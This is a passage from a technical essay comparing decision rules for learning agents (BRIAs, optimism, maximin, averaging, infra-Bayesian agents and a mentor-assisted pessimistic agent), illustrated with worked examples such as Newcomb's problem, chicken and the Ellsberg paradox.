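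Whenever the agent presses the button, the winning hypothesis has bid more than ½ and gets nothing back. Together, the hopeful hypotheses receive about 9.3 in allowances over the first million rounds. The agent therefore gets at most 18 shocks in that time, no matter how many hopeful hypotheses there are, while the optimist would have pressed the button a million times. (This calculation is also original.)

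This is not much help if the reward is real. If it comes after 1,000 shocks, the optimistic hypotheses can't justify that many presses until more than 10³³⁶ rounds have passed. With Sunehag and Hutter's growing budget, the agent reached the same reward in about a million rounds, but received many more shocks along the way.

### Sure payoffs and lotteries

The reasoning about the Adversarial Offer generalises. Suppose one option in each round is sure to pay at least Lₜ if taken. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA's long-run average payoff is then at least the average of Lₜ. For this to hold, the agent's hypotheses must include all those that run within a given time limit, and it must be possible to identify the option and compute Lₜ within that limit.

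A similar theorem covers lotteries. If one option's payoffs are independent random draws with easily computed means, the BRIA earns at least those means on average. In the evil problem, letting an unpredictable coin pick the box earns $505 on average, so a BRIA with that option learns to earn at least that much. Without the coin, it learns to take the shiny box for $10.

The payoffs can be pseudorandom, as long as nobody with the agent's computing power can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds on which the average payoff differs from the average of the means. (The paper's formula omits the division by the number of rounds, but the proof needs it.) The lottery has to be unpredictable to the agent as well as to its hypotheses, because the agent's own computations determine when the tests take place.

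BRIAs generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends, because only the payoffs of options they actually take count. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Newcomb's problem, where taking one box always brings the $1,000,000, so the BRIA learns to do that. The theorem on sure payoffs also implies a less attractive result, which they don't discuss. Once the blackmail letter about the scandal has arrived, paying always costs less than refusing, so a BRIA that faces this choice repeatedly learns to pay.

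A BRIA also does badly in Agent Simulates Predictor, according to another original calculation. One hypothesis computes q, the predictor's probability of action 1, then recommends action 2 and promises $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. It always keeps its promise, so the BRIA must earn that much on average, which is possible only if it takes action 2 in nearly every round. The predictor learns to expect this, so q goes to zero and the agent ends up with $1,000 per round. ADT with both the linked and fixed models gets about $999,000.

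### Two BRIAs in a game

When two BRIAs play each other, the theorem on sure payoffs implies that each player averages at least its *maximin*, the most it can guarantee with a single fixed move. This holds provided the player's hypotheses include the simplest deterministic ones. The maximin is 0.8 in chicken and 1 in Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players strictly more than their maximin, some pair of BRIAs settles arbitrarily close to that pattern, whatever hypotheses the two players must cover. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. In chicken, the drivers could take turns going straight and average 0.9 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players could cooperate in nearly every round, even though a BRIA chooses its actions for the current round's payoff and not to avoid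 later retaliation.

The proof depends on when the players run their tests. In most rounds they follow the pattern and test nothing. In a small share of rounds, one player tests the hypotheses that promise more than that player expects, while the other makes whichever move hurts the first player most. In chicken, a hypothesis that promises 1 for going straight is then tested only when the other driver also goes straight, so its record falls without limit and the player may reject it.

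This is allowed because coverage requires infinitely many tests but doesn't require them to be representative. The same trick can therefore support bad outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, two BRIAs could defect in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the other 1%, for an average of 1.01 each. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible under the theory, but not that it is likely.

Oesterheld told Filan that he was still unsure what to conclude. Exact copies learn to cooperate, because a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins both auctions at once and gets only the payoff for mutual defection. But cooperation breaks down if the hypotheses can find some way to defect independently of the other player, for example by basing their recommendation on the colour of a pixel that only one player sees. In his experiments the agents generally learned to defect, although the hypotheses were simple and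 didn't try to coordinate with their counterparts.

The four crashes in a million rounds of chicken also depended on the drivers being exact copies. If the drivers listed the hypotheses in different orders, one could act on Win while the other swerved, and would then get the promised payoff of 1.

### How long the long run is

All these guarantees hold only in the limit, and convergence can take extremely long. Oesterheld told Filan that the speed depends mainly on how soon a good hypothesis receives enough money to win and how much money goes to bad hypotheses in the meantime. The allowances control both. The table compares the allowance schedule used so far with a more generous one that also satisfies the paper's conditions.

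| Allowance for hypothesis i in round t | Rounds until the tenth hypothesis can outbid 0.8 | Crashes in chicken in a million rounds | Most the agent can overestimate in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t × i²) | About 3 × 10³⁴ | 4 | 24 |
| 1/(√t × i²) | About 1,700 | About 620 | About 3,300 |

If only its tenth hypothesis were good, an agent using the first schedule would effectively never find out. With the second schedule, it would find out quickly but have about 150 times as many crashes. The theory doesn't specify which schedule to use, so somebody has to choose, as with the penalty on complicated models.

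The agent also judges each choice by that round's reward alone. In Oesterheld's example, a BRIA should take a blue box that brings a high reward now, even though it also brings low rewards for the next 1,000 rounds. If the task comes in separate episodes, the agent can treat a plan for a whole episode as a single option. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggests that hypotheses could promise the discounted total of future rewards, which they would receive gradually through the auction. He thinks this probably works but hasn't analysed it in detail. A hypothesis with a good plan for 100 rounds would have to bid less, because a poor hypothesis might outbid it halfway through and spoil the plan.

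### Tests that cost too much

A logical inductor can try out an untested trader by giving it so little money that it barely moves the prices, but an agent can't test a hypothesis this way because it can't take a small fraction of an action. Oesterheld accepts that if one hypothesis is "just a complete disaster", the agent will follow it every once in a while.

In the earlier example, jumping ends all reward, staying is worth ½ per round, and an optimistic hypothesis, second on the list, promises 1 for jumping. Under the first schedule of allowances, that hypothesis can outbid ½ in round 5. The agent then jumps and gets no reward from then on. It still counts as a BRIA because its estimates soon fall to match its rewards. The theorem on sure payoffs also holds, since no option guarantees any reward after the jump.

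In one respect the danger is greater than under ADT, where a short list of models limits which actions the agent tries. A BRIA that covers every efficiently computable hypothesis has no such protection. For any option that is always available, one of those hypotheses recommends it every time and promises a reward of 1. Unless the agent's own estimate reaches 1 and stays there, it has to keep taking that option, however bad the results have been. A designer could leave the dangerous hypotheses off the list, but would need to know in advance which options are ruinous.

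## Averaging over the models, or preparing for the worst

Neither optimistic selection nor a BRIA takes into account how likely a hypothesis is, or how bad it would be to act on it if it were false. Decision theory has several older rules for choosing an action when there is more than one model, and each accounts for something that optimism ignores.

### Five rules and one table

Suppose an agent has always taken the action Keep and received 4 every time. Its three models agree about Keep but disagree about Switch and Gamble, which it has never tried.

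| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Switch | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Gamble | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Here mᵢ(a) is the payoff of action a in model i, and bestᵢ is the highest payoff of any action in that model. Each rule scores every action. The agent takes the action with the highest score, except under minimax regret, where it takes the one with the lowest.

| Rule | Score of action a | Keep | Switch | Gamble | Choice |
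|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax | maxᵢ mᵢ(a) | 4 | 8 | 10 | Gamble |
| Maximin | minᵢ mᵢ(a) | 4 | 3 | 0 | Keep |
| Hurwicz's criterion, α = 0.5 | α maxᵢ mᵢ(a) + (1 − α) minᵢ mᵢ(a) | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | Switch |
| Minimax regret | maxᵢ [bestᵢ − mᵢ(a)] | 6 | 7 | 5 | Gamble |
| Averaging, equal weights | Σ pᵢ mᵢ(a) | 4 | 4.67 | 4.33 | Switch |

Optimistic selection is maximax applied to the models that pass the reality filter. Picking the most promising model and then its best action gives the same result as picking the action with the highest payoff in any of these models.

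Hurwicz's criterion ranges from maximin (α = 0) to maximax (α = 1). In this example, the agent keeps if α is below 0.2, switches if it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and gambles if it is above 0.6. Averaging is just as flexible. The agent gambles if model 1 has 40% of the weight and the others have 30% each, but keeps if model 3 has 80% and the others have 10% each.

Minimax regret agrees with optimism here because the largest losses in the table come from not gambling when model 1 is true. But under this rule, adding an action the agent would never take can change its choice. For example, a fourth action, Long Shot, might pay 10 in model 2 and nothing in the other two. Its largest regret is 10, so the agent would never take it. But adding it raises Gamble's largest regret to 7, while Keep's stays at 6, so the agent now chooses Keep.

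### Arguments for the rules

The result of weighting the models equally depends on how we count them, so equal weights are less neutral than they look for an agent that has no idea which model is true. If we split model 1 into two models that differ only in an irrelevant detail, equal weights on the resulting four models give Gamble an average of 5.75 and Switch 4.25, so the agent gambles.

Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz argued in 1972 that, under complete ignorance, neither such a split nor removing an option the agent wouldn't have chosen should affect the choice. Together with two milder conditions, these requirements leave only rules that judge each action by its best and worst payoffs alone. These rules include Hurwicz's criterion and its extremes, maximax and maximin.

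This argument gives optimism some support, but no more than it gives pessimism, because it doesn't fix the value of α. It also implies that an action that yields 10 in one model and 0 in the other 999 gets the same score as an action that yields 0 in one model and 10 in the other 999. That is tolerable only if the agent has no idea how likely the models are.

The case for averaging rests on consistency between choices. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derive averaging from requirements on which bets an agent accepts. The agent must accept at least one side of every bet. If it accepts two bets, it must also accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. It must accept a bet that can't lose and refuse one that is certain to lose. For any agent that meets these requirements, there is exactly one set of probabilities under which it accepts every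 bet with a positive average payoff and refuses every bet with a negative one.

Optimism violates the requirement about sums, as the earlier example of two bets on one coin showed. A cautious agent violates the requirement to accept at least one side of every bet. If it thinks the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, an even $1 bet on either heads or tails loses $0.20 on average in the worst case, so the agent refuses both.

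But the axioms don't give the agent its probabilities. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers averaging essentially correct for someone who has judged everything relevant and thought through the implications. People are rarely in that position, and are often too unsure to assign probabilities.

A more general version of maximin allows for partial knowledge. The agent has a set P of probability distributions over the models and scores each action by

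min over p in P of Σ pᵢ mᵢ(a).

This rule is ordinary maximin if P contains every distribution and averaging if P contains only one. Suppose the agent in the table is confident only that each model has at least a 25% chance of being true. The worst averages are then 4 for Keep, 4.25 for Switch and 3.25 for Gamble, so the agent switches.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates the worst-case rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has the chosen colour. People usually value red and black equally, but pay less for either bet on the unknown urn. No single probability of drawing red from that urn explains this, because the expected payoffs of the two bets would then add up to $100, as they do for the known urn. If the agent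 allows anything from 40 to 60 red balls in the unknown urn, the worst-case value of a bet on either colour is $40, compared with $50 for the known urn. An optimist would value each bet on the unknown urn at $60.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the rule in 1989. In the usual theory, an agent who prefers A to B must still do so when both are mixed with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure payoff. They also require that mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning regardless of what the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50, although each bet alone is worth $40.

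People make these choices, but that doesn't show that they should. Sunehag and Hutter accept that expected utility describes human behaviour poorly, and think it is better suited to prescribing choices or designing artificial agents.

### Is optimism wishful thinking?

The agent in the table gambles because it acts on model 1, which it does only because that model's promise is 10. If Gamble yielded 7 in model 1, the agent would act on model 2, even though its evidence for the two models would be the same. This looks like wishful thinking, since whether the agent uses a hypothesis depends on the hypothesis's value.

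The usual reply is again that the agent tests the model without believing it. Suppose the agent in the table makes the same decision 1,000 times and removes any model that predicts the wrong payoff. Its total loss compared with always taking the best action is as follows.

| Rule | If model 1 is true | If model 2 is true | If model 3 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Averaging, starting with equal weights | 7 | 0 | 5 |
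| Maximin | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The optimist gambles once and learns from the payoff of 10, 3 or 0 which model is true. The averaging agent switches first. If it receives 3, it still can't tell model 1 from model 3, so it gambles next. The maximin agent keeps forever and learns nothing. In a repeated choice like this, optimism seems sensible.

The reply fails if the agent decides only once or can't see the result, like the farmer whose new treatment had no visible effect. If the payoffs in the table stay hidden until the last round, the optimist gambles all 1,000 times, and loses 4,000 if model 3 is true. It acts on model 1 throughout because that model would be good news, so the charge of wishful thinking is fair.

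So the reply works only if a trial's result could contradict the model and the agent would respond to that result. ADT's filter doesn't respond in the case of the commenter's Spoofer, which survives every crash. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the trial can't contradict the fixed model, because an agent that acts on that model receives the payoff it predicts. Payoffs fall later, as the predictor learns to expect action 2, but the fixed model accounts for those lower payoffs too. Choosing between the linked and fixed models by the payoffs they predict doesn't test either one.

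### When the prior decides forever

Averaging has its own difficulty with models like these. A Bayesian agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the latest observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two models give every observation the same probability, the ratio of their weights never changes, so it is permanently set by the agent's initial weights, called its *prior*.

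In Agent Simulates Predictor, let w be the weight on the linked model and q the predictor's probability of action 1. The averages are:

- action 1: 1,000,000w + (1 − w) × 1,000,000q;
- action 2: 1,000 + (1 − w) × 1,000,000q.

Action 1 is better whenever w is above 0.001, whatever q is. An agent with w = 0.002 therefore ends up with $1,000,000 per round, and an agent with w = 0.0005 ends up with $1,000. Both receive what their models predict, so neither has any reason to reconsider.

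The next table extends the comparison to chicken with Copy and Delusion, and to the evil problem with its linked and fixed models. The figures for averaging and maximin are original calculations. The last column gives the weight that the linked model, or Copy, must have for averaging to get the best result in the table.

| Problem | Optimism with ADT's filter | Averaging, equal weights | Maximin | Weight needed |
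|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Simulates Predictor | $999,001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 or $1,000,000 | Over 0.1% |
| Chicken | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Over 10% |
| Evil problem | $5.05 | $5.10 | $10 | At least 99% |

Averaging with equal weights beats optimism in every row, which counts against ADT. But the weight needed varies widely between problems, and the agent's experience can't correct a bad prior. An optimist that has always taken action 2 in Agent Simulates Predictor will switch to action 1 however little weight anyone would give the linked model.

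Maximin's result in the first row depends on the starting value of q. The worst case is $1,000,000 × q for action 1 and $1,000 for action 2. If q starts above 0.001, the agent takes action 1, q rises, and it keeps the full $1,000,000. If q starts at zero, the agent always takes action 2. The pessimist considered earlier, which acts on the model with the lowest promise, does worse. At q = 0.5 it would act on the fixed model and take action 2, whereas maximin recommends action 1.

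### Pessimism within a hypothesis, optimism between hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed from 2020, is a worst-case theory for environments that an agent can't model fully. Such environments are hard to avoid when other agents are involved. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. If Alice uses a strategy that does well against everything in the class, her strategy may itself lie outside it, and then Bob's assumption about her is false.

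An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. For each action, it gives a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes and leaves open which one applies in a given round. Kosoy's example is an agent that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the two destinations depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The agent can learn the expected total but doesn't try to predict the split. It chooses the light settings that give the best result when each setting is judged by its worst possible split.

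The regret of such an agent over T rounds is

T × V* − expected total reward, where V* = maxₐ min over P in h*(a) of E[reward].

Here h* is the true hypothesis, and h*(a) is the set of distributions it allows for action a. V* is an easier standard than the best action in hindsight, because it is only what the agent could have guaranteed if it had known h*.

The agent still has to find out which hypothesis is true, and Kosoy and Pathak use optimism for this. Their simpler algorithm maintains a guess about which average outcomes each action can have. The guess starts as a small set, and a smaller set has a better worst case, so the worst-case reward estimates tend to be too high. The agent picks the action with the best worst case and repeats it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls inside the guess, the reward is at least as good as the estimate. If it falls outside, the agent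 enlarges the guess, which can happen only a limited number of times.

So the agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, because trials can correct a wrong guess, and pessimistic about whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The simpler algorithm's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For problems where linear equations restrict the average outcomes, Kosoy and Pathak also give a polynomial-time algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T, which is 1,000 by the same calculation. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for them is very unlikely.

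Some hypotheses in this theory closely resemble those of a BRIA. The hypotheses in one class from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) make predictions only about a recommended action, setting a minimum for its expected reward plus a score for the next state.

Worst-case planning also needs a special way of updating on evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance in both of an agent's models. In model X, the agent's plan yields 0.2 if the event happens and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.6. In model Y, the plan yields 0.4 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.2. Y is the worst case, so the agent has planned for Y. If the event happens and the agent ignores what the plan would have yielded otherwise, X becomes the worst case, and the agent may abandon its plan. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the value of the outcome that didn't happen.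 The averages remain 0.6 and 0.2, so it continues to plan for Y.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent. In their most informative experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes gives a loss of 1,000. Unlike the Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world.

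| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its regret is about a hundred times higher than the Bayesian's. Taking the worse arm 99 times would produce a loss of 39.6. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret is linear, so its average loss doesn't go to zero.

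Their agent also takes one box in a small Newcomb's problem when the predictor is more than 55% accurate. But they gave it a complete model in which the prediction depends on its policy. This is like giving ADT only the linked model, so the result doesn't show how a worst-case agent would find that model among others.

### A pessimist that needs a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) takes the optimistic agent from Sunehag and Hutter's later work and replaces the maximum over models with a minimum. The resulting agent selects models in order of current weight, highest first, until they cover a fraction β of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those models. At β = 0.95, it ignores only the least probable models, whose combined weight is at most 5%.

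They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For any event within a chosen class of computational complexity, the agent has a model that matches the true one until the event happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Observations before the event can't lower this model's weight relative to the true one, which also causes a problem for averaging. If β is high enough, the disaster model stays in the set, and the agent avoids the event. This works even if the designers never thought of the event or can't define it.

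The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least 1 − (1 − β)/d, where d is the initial weight of the disaster model. If d is 0.001, this bound reaches 99% only at β = 0.99999. At β = 0.95, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

This agent would avoid the jump that ends all reward, which optimists and BRIAs both take. But the proof applies to harmless events as well as disasters, so the agent has little reason to try anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, such as a human, who sometimes chooses for the agent. The agent asks more often when it thinks the mentor might earn much more reward than it would, and the probability of asking goes to zero over time. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor.

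A pessimistic agent can also do better than its mentor by choosing among the mentor's own actions. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. But it probably won't try anything the mentor wouldn't. If the mentor always takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never take the $10 bill.
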